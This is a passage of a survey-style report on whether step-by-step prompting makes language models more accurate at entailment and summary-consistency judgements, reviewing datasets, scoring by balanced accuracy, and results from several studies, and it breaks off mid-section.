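# Chain-of-thought prompting and entailment judgements by language models: accuracy, false reasoning, and whether the reasoning tracks the verdict

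## What an entailment judgement is and how it is scored

Textual entailment holds between two texts when a reader who accepts the first, called the premise, may conclude the second, called the hypothesis. Computer scientists call the task of deciding whether it holds natural language inference (NLI). People commonly use it to check a text against its source. A summary of a news article is reliable only if the article entails it, and a chatbot's answer that cites a document is reliable only if the document entails the answer. Many people now use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for these checks.

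Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a language model to write out its reasoning step by step instead of giving only the answer. In 2022 the technique brought large gains on arithmetic problems, and researchers soon tried it on entailment, where they still disagree about its effect. Some think it makes the judgements more accurate, and others think it adds little or does harm. A third view is that it mainly changes which inferences a model accepts, so a change in score may reflect a different standard for entailment more than a difference in skill. Most of the direct tests used models from 2022 to 2024, which have long since been superseded, so the model and date matter for every result.

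### Premise, hypothesis and label

Most NLI datasets use three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave these examples:

| Label | Status of the new caption | Example hypothesis |
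|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Definitely true of the photo | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Might be true of the photo | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | Definitely false of the photo | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

The resulting Stanford corpus, SNLI, holds 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, four more workers chose a label, and a label became the official one if at least three of the five people agreed on it. At least three agreed on 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%. An individual's label matched the official one 89% of the time. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs. A model that scores around 90% on SNLI therefore matches the majority label about as often as a single annotator does, which leaves little room for better reasoning to raise the score.

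The label for even a simple pair of sentences can depend on a convention. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they don't. Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by having the premise and hypothesis describe the same photo.

Logicians use the word entailment more strictly. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) distinguish several relations that are all called entailment. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall" because the inference depends only on the form of the sentences and holds for any name or adjectives. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only given what the words mean. "Some students managed to pass the exam" merely suggests that some students failed, but many readers would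 draw that conclusion, and an NLI dataset might well label it as entailment.

In such datasets, the label depends on what typical annotators accept. Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote a 2006 proposal by the linguist Christopher Manning that the standard should be whatever an awake, careful and moderately informed person would happily infer, with semanticists expressly excluded from the judging. By that standard, the sentence about dogs in the field does entail the one about animals outdoors, though a strict logician could object that a field may lie under a stadium roof. Other datasets, including RuleTaker and ProofWriter, contain stilted English sentences generated from formal logic, so every label has an exact justification. "Entailment" thus means formal entailment in some experiments and an ordinary reader's inference in others, and researchers dispute which a language model should apply.

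### Checking a summary or a claim against a document

A summary is factually consistent with its source document if the document supports every statement in the summary. Judging this is an entailment task, with the document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) puts six existing datasets of news summaries into this form. Each item has a document, a summary and a label, either consistent or inconsistent.

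Fact-checking merges the three labels into two because a checker usually doesn't need to distinguish claims the document contradicts from claims it leaves open. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small fact-checking model, maps both neutral and contradiction to "unsupported". The labels describe whether the document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Laban and colleagues point out that a summary can be accurate but inconsistent with the article if it adds correct background that the article lacks.

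A sentence can contain several claims, and it counts as supported only if all of them are. *MiniCheck* gives an example based on an interview about airline delays. The sentence to check says that some airlines blame factors beyond their control, such as weather and labour problems, "but experts disagree". It contains four claims: airlines blame the weather, airlines blame labour problems, experts reject the weather excuse, and experts reject the labour excuse. In the interview, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labour one. Three of the four claims hold, so the verdict on the whole sentence is "unsupported". To reach it, a checker must combine remarks by two speakers and notice that the expert's disagreement applies only to labour.

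Models trained on short sentence pairs did badly at this. Laban and colleagues cite an earlier test in which off-the-shelf NLI models reached 52% accuracy at spotting inconsistent summaries, barely above chance. In their example, a model that read a whole article at once gave a probability of 0.91 that the article entailed a three-sentence summary, even though the last sentence had no support. They fixed this by comparing every summary sentence with every article sentence and keeping the highest score for each summary sentence. The three scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which lowered the average to 0.67 and showed which sentence was unsupported.

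An experimenter can instead give a general-purpose language model the article and summary and ask whether they are consistent. Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) did this with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*. Their prompt defined a summary as consistent if the article supported all the information in it, and they counted hedged replies such as "mostly consistent" as inconsistent.

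### Ways of asking

Luo and colleagues compared two prompts that differ only in the last line. The direct-answer prompt ends with "Answer (yes or no):" and requests only the verdict. The zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt ends with "Explain your reasoning step by step then answer (yes or no) the question". "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) introduced the idea, using the phrase "Let's think step by step". That method called the model once to obtain the reasoning and again, with the reasoning pasted in, to extract the answer, which guaranteed that the final answer came after the reasoning. Luo and colleagues used a single prompt, which doesn't guarantee this order, and some of ChatGPT's replies opened with the verdict.

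The older approach is to put worked examples in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight arithmetic problems with written-out solutions, and the models wrote out solutions to new problems in the same way. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) applied this to entailment, with 32 example pairs per prompt. They tried putting each example's explanation before its label (explain-then-predict) and after it (predict-then-explain).

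Their entailment examples came from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a version of SNLI with explanations written by people. Annotators saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote a sentence using them. Their explanations therefore justify a label they already knew. For "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and "A man is touching a truck", the explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it. Each training pair has one explanation and each test pair has three. Camburu and colleagues graded a sample of 1,000 and estimated the error rate at just under 10% overall, but near 20% for entailment pairs, where the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise and annotators found little to add.

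The order of verdict and explanation matters because a language model writes one word at a time, choosing each word based on the text before it. An explanation can therefore influence the verdict only if the model writes it first, and even then it might not.

A request for an explanation can affect the verdict even when the explanation comes afterwards, because the request is in the prompt, ahead of everything the model writes. Ye and Durrett make a similar point about predict-then-explain prompts, where the worked explanations in the prompt can affect the label although the model's own explanation cannot. The size of such effects is unclear. When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning in their examples to after the answer, two large models from 2022 did about as well on arithmetic word problems as with no reasoning at all. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told newer models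 to state the answer at once and then justify it, and accuracy rose in about 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest relative gains were on competition mathematics, while the gain was only about 1% on the kind of word problem that Wei and colleagues had used. None of the benchmarks Sin and colleagues describe is a dedicated entailment test, so the size of the effect on entailment judgements is unknown. Their result is still a reason not to treat a verdict-then-explanation prompt as equivalent to a direct-answer prompt.

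A reasoning model writes a long trace before it answers, without being asked to. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the first version, R1-Zero, was trained with a fixed template that put the reasoning before the answer. Training rewarded correct final answers and proper formatting, not whether the reasoning was valid. Some commercial models let the user turn the trace on or off. Anthropic's documentation lists several Claude models on which "thinking" is off until the user turns it on, and the model then decides when and how deeply to think. An experimenter can therefore compare the same model with and without a trace. On a model that reasons by default, however, asking only for the verdict does not remove the reasoning. Anthropic's interface can also return a summary of the trace, so the reader may not see all of it.

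### Scoring the verdicts

SNLI has nearly equal numbers of the three labels, so plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the official label, works well enough, and a model that always gave the same label would score about 33%. Summary datasets are far more lopsided. In the SummaC collection the share of consistent summaries runs from 6.6% in one dataset to 90.6% in another, SummEval. Laban and colleagues therefore score with balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of case:

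$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Here *TP* is the number of consistent summaries that the model labels consistent, and *FN* is the number of them that it labels inconsistent. *TN* is the number of inconsistent summaries that the model labels inconsistent, and *FP* is the number of them that it labels consistent.

The SummEval test set shows why this matters. It has 850 summaries, of which 770 are consistent and 80 are not. (Three experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5, and Laban and colleagues count it as consistent only if all three gave a 5.) Compare a program that always answers "consistent" with an invented judge that gets 80% of the consistent summaries and 75% of the inconsistent ones right:

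| Judge | Consistent, judged correctly | Inconsistent, judged correctly | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "consistent" | 770 of 770 | 0 of 80 | 90.6% | 50% |
| Invented judge | 616 of 770 | 60 of 80 | 79.5% | 77.5% |

By plain accuracy, the useless program scores eleven points higher. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case from practice. Two automatic judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 36 violations, while the judge with 85% accuracy missed 20. Balanced accuracy reverses the ranking, giving the first judge 75% and the second 81%.

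The measure has two weaknesses for comparing prompts. On SummEval, half of the score depends on only 80 summaries, so changing eight of those verdicts can move the score by five points. For a judge like the invented one, the sampling error is about two and a half points, so a gap of two or three points between prompts on that dataset could easily be noise. The average also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. A judge that accepts every good summary and half of the bad ones scores 75%, as does one that rejects every bad summary and half of the good ones. To see whether a step-by-step prompt makes a model stricter, readers need the separate accuracy rates for good and bad summaries.

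### Verdict, explanation and cause

A reply with both a verdict and an explanation can be judged on whether the verdict is right, whether the explanation is sound, and whether the explanation produced the verdict. Balanced accuracy measures only whether the verdicts are right.

Soundness has two parts, which Ye and Durrett call "factuality" and "consistency". Because "factual consistency" already names a property of summaries, this report instead calls an explanation grounded if it reports the input correctly, and supporting if a human reader would agree that the verdict follows from it. In the airline example, the right verdict is "unsupported". If a model answers "unsupported, because the interview never mentions weather", the verdict is right but the explanation is ungrounded. If it answers "the expert accepts the excuse about weather, so the sentence is supported", the explanation is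 grounded but the verdict does not follow from it. Both replies contain false reasoning, meaning an invalid inference or a misreport of the text, but a score based only on verdicts would give the first reply full marks.

Camburu and colleagues compared the accuracy of labels and explanations, using the small neural networks of 2018. They trained some networks on the hypothesis alone, without the premise. On the first 100 test pairs, one such network got 66 labels right by using words that tend to occur with one label, such as "sleeping" with contradiction. Another, trained to write explanations, scored under 7 out of 100. A third network saw both sentences, predicted the label and then explained it. When its label was right, its explanation was correct only about 35% of the time.

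Whether the explanation produced the verdict is a causal question. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Most later work uses this distinction. A model could give a perfect account of the airline interview and still have answered "unsupported" because the word "disagree" never appears in the interview.

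Camburu and colleagues also built a system in which the label had to depend on the explanation. One network wrote an explanation, and a separate network chose the label from that explanation, without access to the two sentences. Label accuracy fell by about two points, to just under 82%, while the share of correct explanations rose to as much as 64%. A language model that reasons before its verdict can ignore that reasoning, because the article is still available to it when it writes the verdict. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) notes that reasoning which comes before an answer need not have caused it, and tests for this by cutting the reasoning short to see whether the answer changes. Researchers cannot directly observe how a model reaches its verdict, so they rely on indirect tests like this one. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with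 Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

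## The case that step-by-step prompts improve the judgements

To check a claim against a document, a reader often has to find several facts, combine or convert them, and compare the result with the claim. A language model that answers immediately has to do all of this before its first word. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can record intermediate results and use them in what it writes afterwards. If this is why step-by-step prompts work, they should help most when a verdict depends on several facts, and help little when one sentence of the document is enough to decide it.

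Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, give an example in which the claim is that water boils at 100°C and the document gives the boiling point as 212°F. A seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, which answers directly, rejected the claim. A much smaller model, which Rao and Callison-Burch had trained to reason in writing, first wrote that 100°C equals 100°F, but then converted it correctly to 212°F and accepted the claim. Once this intermediate result is written down, the verdict is easy. The two models also differ in their training, so the example illustrates the argument without testing it.

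The airline interview described earlier has the same structure. A model could list the four claims in the sentence, label each as supported or unsupported, and derive the verdict from those labels. Without the list, it has to keep track of two speakers and four claims at once.

Step-by-step prompts clearly help on some tasks. In *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT in June 2023 with and without "Let's think step by step". The prompt raised accuracy from 23.8% to 78.9% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 31.6% to 58.7% on puzzles about who holds which object after a series of swaps. In both tasks, each step depends on the result of the one before. But the same prompt lowered accuracy on two of three sets of common-sense questions, in one case from 61.1% to 55.5%. Its effect on entailment judgements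 therefore depends largely on whether they are more like tracking objects or answering common-sense questions. Qin and colleagues didn't try the prompt on their NLI datasets.

Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write out its reasoning on about 30,400 claims from nine fact-checking datasets. They then examined what kind of reasoning it had used in the 24,100 cases where its verdict matched the official label. In most, it had just found a passage that matched the claim. But in AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of news summaries, about half the cases required it to combine information from several places. The real share may be higher, because they left out the fifth of claims that GPT-4o-mini got wrong, and these could well include the harder ones. So step-by-step prompts have more to offer on some news summaries than on claims that nearly copy a sentence of the source.

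### ChatGPT on six sets of news summaries

Luo and colleagues ran the most direct test of this on summaries. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, the two prompts quoted earlier, which differ only in whether the last line asks for step-by-step reasoning. They sent each request separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

They ran both prompts on the six datasets of the SummaC collection. The scores are balanced accuracy, in per cent:

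| Dataset | Test summaries | Share consistent | Direct answer | Step by step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 400 | 49.8% | 63.3 | 74.3 | +11.0 |
| XSumFaith | 1,250 | 10.2% | 64.7 | 63.1 | −1.6 |
| Polytope | 634 | 6.6% | 56.9 | 61.4 | +4.5 |
| FactCC | 503 | 85.0% | 74.7 | 79.5 | +4.8 |
| SummEval | 850 | 90.6% | 76.5 | 83.3 | +6.8 |
| FRANK | 1,575 | 33.2% | 80.9 | 82.6 | +1.7 |

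The step-by-step prompt did better than the direct prompt on five of the six datasets, and the average score rose from 69.5 to 74.0. With the direct prompt, ChatGPT fell short of the best earlier specialised program for detecting inconsistent summaries on every dataset. It beat the best one on CoGenSumm, SummEval and FRANK when given the step-by-step prompt, although it had no training for the task.

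The CoGenSumm gain is hard to attribute to chance. If it came entirely from inconsistent summaries, ChatGPT caught about 44 more of the 201 in that dataset. The gains on FactCC and SummEval could come from far fewer changed verdicts, seven and eleven respectively, because those test sets contain only about 75 and 80 inconsistent summaries. On Polytope, which has only 42 consistent summaries, four changed verdicts could be enough.

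Luo and colleagues tested one model with one wording of each prompt and report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the scores would change with a second run or a slightly different question. They also tried putting worked examples in the prompt, but gave up because performance was unstable when they changed the labels, order or number of the examples. That is a reason to suspect that the wording of the two main prompts mattered too.

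The scoring could also have favoured the step-by-step prompt, because it counted hedged replies such as "partially consistent" as "inconsistent". A longer reply gives a model more chances to hedge. ChatGPT's main failing was accepting inconsistent summaries, so more hedging would have raised its score even if it had detected no more errors. Luo and colleagues don't report how many hedged replies each prompt produced. Some replies also gave the verdict before the reasoning, so their written steps can't have supplied intermediate results for the verdict.

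The pattern across datasets also doesn't quite fit the argument. In four of the datasets, all the summaries came from systems that were trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles and tend to copy sentences almost word for word. The gains there ranged from 4.5 to 11 points. XSumFaith and part of FRANK contain summaries from systems that were trained on XSum, a BBC dataset, and rephrase much more freely. The step-by-step prompt helped least on these two datasets, with a loss of 1.6 points and a gain of 1.7, although a reworded summary should need more inference than a copied one. Perhaps the prompt helped mainly by making ChatGPT compare two nearly identical sentences more carefully, which is a useful skill but a simpler one than combining facts from across an article.

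### How many bad summaries it caught

An average over good and bad summaries conceals how differently ChatGPT treated them. With the step-by-step prompt, it recognised more than 95% of the consistent summaries in every dataset except XSumFaith, but did much worse on the inconsistent ones. (Luo and colleagues discuss these rates as "sensitivity" and "specificity", but they switch which class counts as positive, so it is safer to name the classes.)

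They plot the two rates in a chart, but the balanced accuracy is enough to work out roughly how many inconsistent summaries ChatGPT caught. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, so:

$$\text{inconsistent caught} = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - \text{consistent recognised}$$

On CoGenSumm, the dataset where the step-by-step prompt helped most, ChatGPT's balanced accuracy was 74.3%. If it recognised 95% of the consistent summaries, it caught 2 × 74.3 − 95 = 53.6% of the inconsistent ones. If it recognised all the consistent ones, it caught 48.6%. The true figure therefore lies between about 49% and 54%, so someone who used that prompt to filter summaries would have let through about half of the inconsistent ones. The same calculation gives 67–72% on SummEval, 65–70% on FRANK and 59–64% on FactCC. On Polytope, where more than nine in ten summaries are inconsistent, ChatGPT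 caught at most 28% of them.

Luo and colleagues give this breakdown only for the step-by-step prompt, so we can't tell what the prompt changed. The 11-point gain on CoGenSumm means the sum of the two rates rose by 22 points. If the direct prompt also recognised 95% of the good summaries, it caught only about 32% of the bad ones, and the reasoning made ChatGPT much better at detecting errors. But if the direct prompt wrongly rejected many good summaries, much of the gain came from accepting them.

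The first explanation has some support, because ChatGPT leaned towards "yes" on another entailment test even when it answered directly. Qin and colleagues found that on RTE, an older set of sentence pairs with two labels, it got 92.5% of the entailed pairs right but only 78.6% of the others. Its predecessor, text-davinci-003, had the opposite lean, with 70.6% of the entailed pairs right and 90.8% of the others, so the lean towards "yes" is not general to language models.

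In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues showed ChatGPT a sentence from an article with two summary sentences, one consistent and one not, and asked which was more consistent. It chose correctly in 85.2% of 373 cases, slightly above a human score of 83.9% from an earlier study, and sometimes pointed out an error that it had missed when shown the inconsistent summary alone. Choosing between two sentences is easier than judging one, because a general bias towards answering "yes" doesn't affect the choice and a slight preference is enough. Even so, the result suggests that ChatGPT missed some errors because it didn't compare the summary with the article, and asking for written steps might correct this.

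### Premises that need several inferences

The argument from intermediate results should apply best to long premises. In *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied these through "entailment verification", a task in which a model decides whether a passage, usually of several sentences, supports a hypothesis. Of the ten datasets they combined, three were NLI datasets, five came from question-answering tests whose answer options they turned into statements, and two used human-written explanations as premises.

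Some items take a single step. "Exposure to sea air can cause scurvy" and "Scurvy is a kind of disease" together imply that scurvy is a disease caused by sea air. The statement about sea air is false, but the task is only to judge whether the premise supports the hypothesis. Other items take more steps. One premise describes *Joe* as a 2013 film that Gary Hawkins adapted from a 1991 novel of the same name, and the hypothesis is that *Joe* was a book before it was a film. A reader has to recognise that the novel is the book and work out which came first. A third kind of item depends on knowledge that the premise lacks, such as whether the director Brian De Palma has won awards for his screenplays.

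Sanyal and colleagues compared GPT-4 with crowdworkers on 100 items from each dataset and found that the two performed about equally well overall. They then took 400 items from the four datasets where GPT-4 and the crowdworkers differed most, and had computer science graduate students sort them by the reasoning required. About a fifth of these items needed several steps, and GPT-4 did much better than the crowdworkers on them. The crowdworkers did slightly better on the one-step items.

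However, Sanyal and colleagues restricted GPT-4's answer to a single token, normally "Yes" or "No", so it couldn't write any steps. It combined several facts better than the crowdworkers did. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, that a model can't combine facts reliably unless it writes them down. Writing them down might still have helped further, but Sanyal and colleagues did not try a step-by-step prompt on this task.

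*CoverBench* (Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues, 2024) compared the two prompts on difficult material. Each of its 733 claims, some true and some false, comes with a source text. The sources average 3,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and include financial tables, legal contracts and biomedical text. Checking a claim may require arithmetic or several steps that depend on one another. To make the task harder, Jacovi and colleagues favoured claims that models disagreed on, or that models failed to label correctly when they saw only the claim.

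They scored the models by macro-F1. F1 for a label is the harmonic mean of precision *P*, the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall *R*, the share of the cases with that label that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 averages this over the two labels, and random guessing on CoverBench scores about 50. These are the results for six of the twelve models they prompted:

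| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2 | 68.9 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 62.7 | 66.5 | +3.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.9 | 62.1 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54.4 | 54.5 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 54.3 | 57.0 | +2.7 |
| Llama-2-70b | 50.3 | 52.6 | +2.3 |

All twelve models scored higher with the step-by-step prompt, by an average of 2.4 points. With 733 claims, the sampling error on each score is nearly two points, so no single model's gain proves much. The agreement among the models is stronger evidence, though they all judged the same claims, so their results aren't independent. CoverBench is better evidence than Luo and colleagues' test in that it covers many models and that Jacovi and colleagues tried a range of prompts before settling on these.

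The gains on CoverBench are small, even though its claims were chosen to require complex reasoning. They shrink slightly, to an average of 1.8 points, excluding the four models (GPT-4o among them) that Jacovi and colleagues used to build the benchmark and whose scores they call unreliable. By comparison, ChatGPT improved by about 55 points on arithmetic word problems. The gains on CoverBench may be small because the main difficulty is finding the right figures in a long document, and careful steps don't help a model that starts from the wrong row of a table.

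An experiment with PaLM-540B, a large Google model from 2022, gives the argument more specific support. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) tested prompts containing worked examples with and without reasoning on several NLI datasets. One was ANLI, whose hypotheses were written by people to fool a model, mostly about premises several sentences long. Reasoning raised accuracy from 55.8% to 58.9% on the second round of ANLI and from 55.8% to 60.6% on the third, but barely changed it on the first. It lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 81.0% on the short photo captions of e-SNLI, and from 84.8% to 79.1% on RTE. Gains on the harder, longer items and losses on the short ones are roughly what one would expect if intermediate results matter only when a verdict needs them.

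The losses disappeared when the experimenters sampled many chains of reasoning for each item and took the most common verdict. This method, called self-consistency, beat direct answers on all five tests, scoring 88.4% on e-SNLI and 86.3% on RTE. A single chain can go wrong at any step, and a vote removes many of these errors. Self-consistency also takes many times as much computation as a direct answer, so a fairer comparison would give the direct prompt extra attempts too.

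### Newer models and built-in reasoning

More recent evidence comes mainly from models trained to reason. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared two ordinary models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, using about 1,600 claims from 14 fact-checking datasets. Wrong labels had been corrected and ambiguous cases removed. The reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 81.7 in macro-F1, against 78.1 for the original, and the reasoning version of Qwen2.5 32B scored 82.9, against 81.2.

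Every prompt in that test asked for step-by-step reasoning, so these are gains from trained reasoning over prompted reasoning. The test had no direct-answer prompt for comparison. The gains also don't consistently rise with the complexity of the claims. On the claims taken from CoverBench, the reasoning version of Llama gained 6.3 points, but the reasoning version of Qwen gained only 0.7. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt raised the ordinary Llama model's score to 84.8, a larger gain than reasoning training gave. Seo and colleagues suspect that examples help because instructions alone can't cover all the borderline cases. If so, the standard for what counts as support would matter at least as much as the reasoning steps. They also trained a small verifier to answer with or without reasoning, and it scored 83.8 both ways.

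Gains are larger in a related task, where a model judges the quality of other models' responses. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that switching on the "thinking" mode of Qwen 3 models raised their accuracy by about 10.5 points, while seven worked examples without thinking added 4.5. But such a judge may have to solve the original problem before it can tell which response is right, whereas an entailment judge is given the source text. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared Qwen 3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with and without thinking. The potential gain from choosing the better mode for each case shrank as the models grew, because the larger ones were already more accurate without reasoning. If that trend continues, results from small models overstate how much a step-by-step prompt would help a leading model of 2026.

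Very small models may be unable to use their own reasoning steps. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) found that a step-by-step prompt made Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with one billion parameters, less accurate at checking claims against documents. The model benefited from reasoning only after they had trained it on thousands of written-out examples.

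## The case that they add little or lower accuracy

Checking the claim that water boils at 100°C required a conversion to Fahrenheit, but most everyday entailment judgements need no calculation. To see that "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", a reader only has to know that dogs are animals and that fields are outdoors, and writing this down makes the judgement no easier. On the second view, step-by-step text helps a model with operations such as adding, counting or applying a rule of logic, so it adds little to judgements that need no such operations, and may make them less accurate if the model writes something false before giving its verdict.

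Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, make the fullest case for this view. They call a problem symbolic if it has a natural translation into a formal system that people agree on, as 12 × 4 does. Their example of a non-symbolic problem is where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. You could formalise it with predicate logic or a physics simulation, but there is no agreed way to do so. They treat the distinction as a matter of degree.

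To find out what the written steps contribute on symbolic problems, they separated planning from execution. The model first wrote a plan, which was a Python program for arithmetic problems and a set of logical formulas for logic problems. It then either answered directly from the plan or worked through the plan step by step. In a third version, a Python interpreter or a theorem prover executed the plan. For many models and datasets, the plan alone accounted for only a minor part of the gain from the written steps. The models did well only when they also wrote out the execution, and the interpreter or prover usually did even better.

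In the airline interview, the plan would be the list of four claims. Checking each claim requires reading, not calculation, and combining the four results is trivial. The hard part is noticing that the expert rejects only the labour excuse, and a model that misreads the interview will repeat the mistake when it writes out its reasoning. A defender of step-by-step prompts could answer that the list at least stops the model from overlooking a claim. Results on arithmetic can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns judgements that combine several facts without calculating anything.

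### Results from 110 papers

Sprague and colleagues also searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared the two kinds of prompt on the same model and dataset, with 1,218 comparisons between them. Where a paper tried several versions of a prompt, they used the best one. They left out methods that call the model several times, such as self-consistency, and models specially trained on written reasoning.

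Step-by-step prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Across the other eleven task categories, the average score was 56.8 with step-by-step prompts and 56.1 without.

One of those eleven categories is "entailment", which covers NLI and fact verification. The paper shows results for this category only as points on a chart. The 0.7-point average also covers translation, common-sense questions and sentiment classification, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect on entailment. Sprague and colleagues put syllogisms under logical reasoning, one of the three categories that gained. Their entailment result therefore concerns the inferences an ordinary reader would draw, and chain-of-thought prompting may still help with formal entailment.

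Critics also argue that the comparison favours step-by-step prompts because they use more computation than direct ones. A fair test would give both methods the same amount, for example by asking the model the question in several different wordings and combining the direct answers. Under such a test, a gain of 0.7 points might disappear. This objection matters less to someone who only wants the better of two prompts and can spare the extra computation, though that computation might be more useful elsewhere.

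Sprague and colleagues list one NLI dataset, CommitmentBank, among the exceptions. It tests whether a speaker is committed to something mentioned in a subordinate clause. For instance, most readers infer from "I don't think she realised that the shop had closed" that the shop had closed, but they don't if "believed" replaces "realised". This doesn't require arithmetic or formal logic, so if the gain is real, step-by-step text must sometimes help in another way. A model that spells out what "realised" implies may be less likely to answer from the surface of the sentence. However, CommitmentBank is on the list because its gain was among the ten largest outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic. In a collection this large, a few results will be high by luck, so one high result is weak evidence about NLI in general.

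A more recent exception is *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026), which tested nine small or inexpensive models on ContractNLI, a dataset in which models judge whether a contract entails a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% with a direct prompt to 65.5% with a step-by-step one. But Vaddi counted any reply without a recognisable label as wrong, and the gain came from weaker models that often failed to give one when asked directly. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-A3B, the two best models on the dataset, gained nothing. The step-by-step prompt therefore seems to have helped mainly by getting some models to give a usable answer, rather than by improving how they read contracts.

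### Tests on fourteen models

Sprague and colleagues then ran their own experiments, with 14 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 datasets. They included no standard NLI dataset such as SNLI, but several of their datasets resemble one kind of entailment judgement or another. These are averages over the 14 models, calculated from their results, in per cent:

| Dataset | Task | Direct answer | Step by step |
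|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 32.1 | 84.4 |
| FOLIO | Formal entailment from English premises | 58.1 | 64.7 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that need several background facts | 68.7 | 73.0 |
| MuSiQue | Questions that link facts from several passages | 63.5 | 62.4 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | Choosing the answer that a passage supports | 73.5 | 73.2 |

FOLIO uses the labels true, false and unknown, which correspond closely to entailment, contradiction and neutral. Twelve of the 14 models did better on it with the step-by-step prompt, and GPT-4o gained 17 points. Reading comprehension on the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, is closer to checking a claim against a document. The prompt made no difference there on average.

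MuSiQue and StrategyQA both require a model to combine facts, so on the first view the prompt should help with both. It had no overall benefit on MuSiQue. It helped on StrategyQA, with significant gains for ten models, though GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with it. Sprague and colleagues point out that StrategyQA's creators designed it to reward breaking a question into parts. They argue that the benefit is small because the steps are easy to execute once the model has identified them.

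The prompt helped more on invented murder mysteries, where the culprit is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.8% to 87.6%. These stories are long and require a lot of common sense, but a simple rule determines the answer. Some factual-consistency checks have a similar structure, because a summary passes only if each of its claims does. Sprague and colleagues' account therefore doesn't rule out gains on long summaries with many claims, and it suggests that the gains depend on how much the model has to keep track of.

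The researchers tested their explanation within one dataset, MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. Cases with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from step-by-step prompts. The small gains on CoverBench described earlier also fit this explanation, since many of its claims concern financial tables and some need arithmetic.

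### The summary prompts on a second collection

Studies of news summaries give more direct evidence. Luo and colleagues compared two prompts and found that the step-by-step one improved ChatGPT's judgements on five of six datasets. But another group tried the same prompts and found that the step-by-step one made the judgements worse.

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, assembled AggreFact, a collection of nine datasets of summaries that people had checked for consistency. They suspected that error detectors had mainly improved at spotting the crude mistakes of outdated summarisers, so they grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The newest group came from BART, PEGASUS and T5, models trained on large amounts of text and then adapted to summarising. The paper's 2023 revision added ChatGPT as an error detector, using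 Luo and colleagues' prompts.

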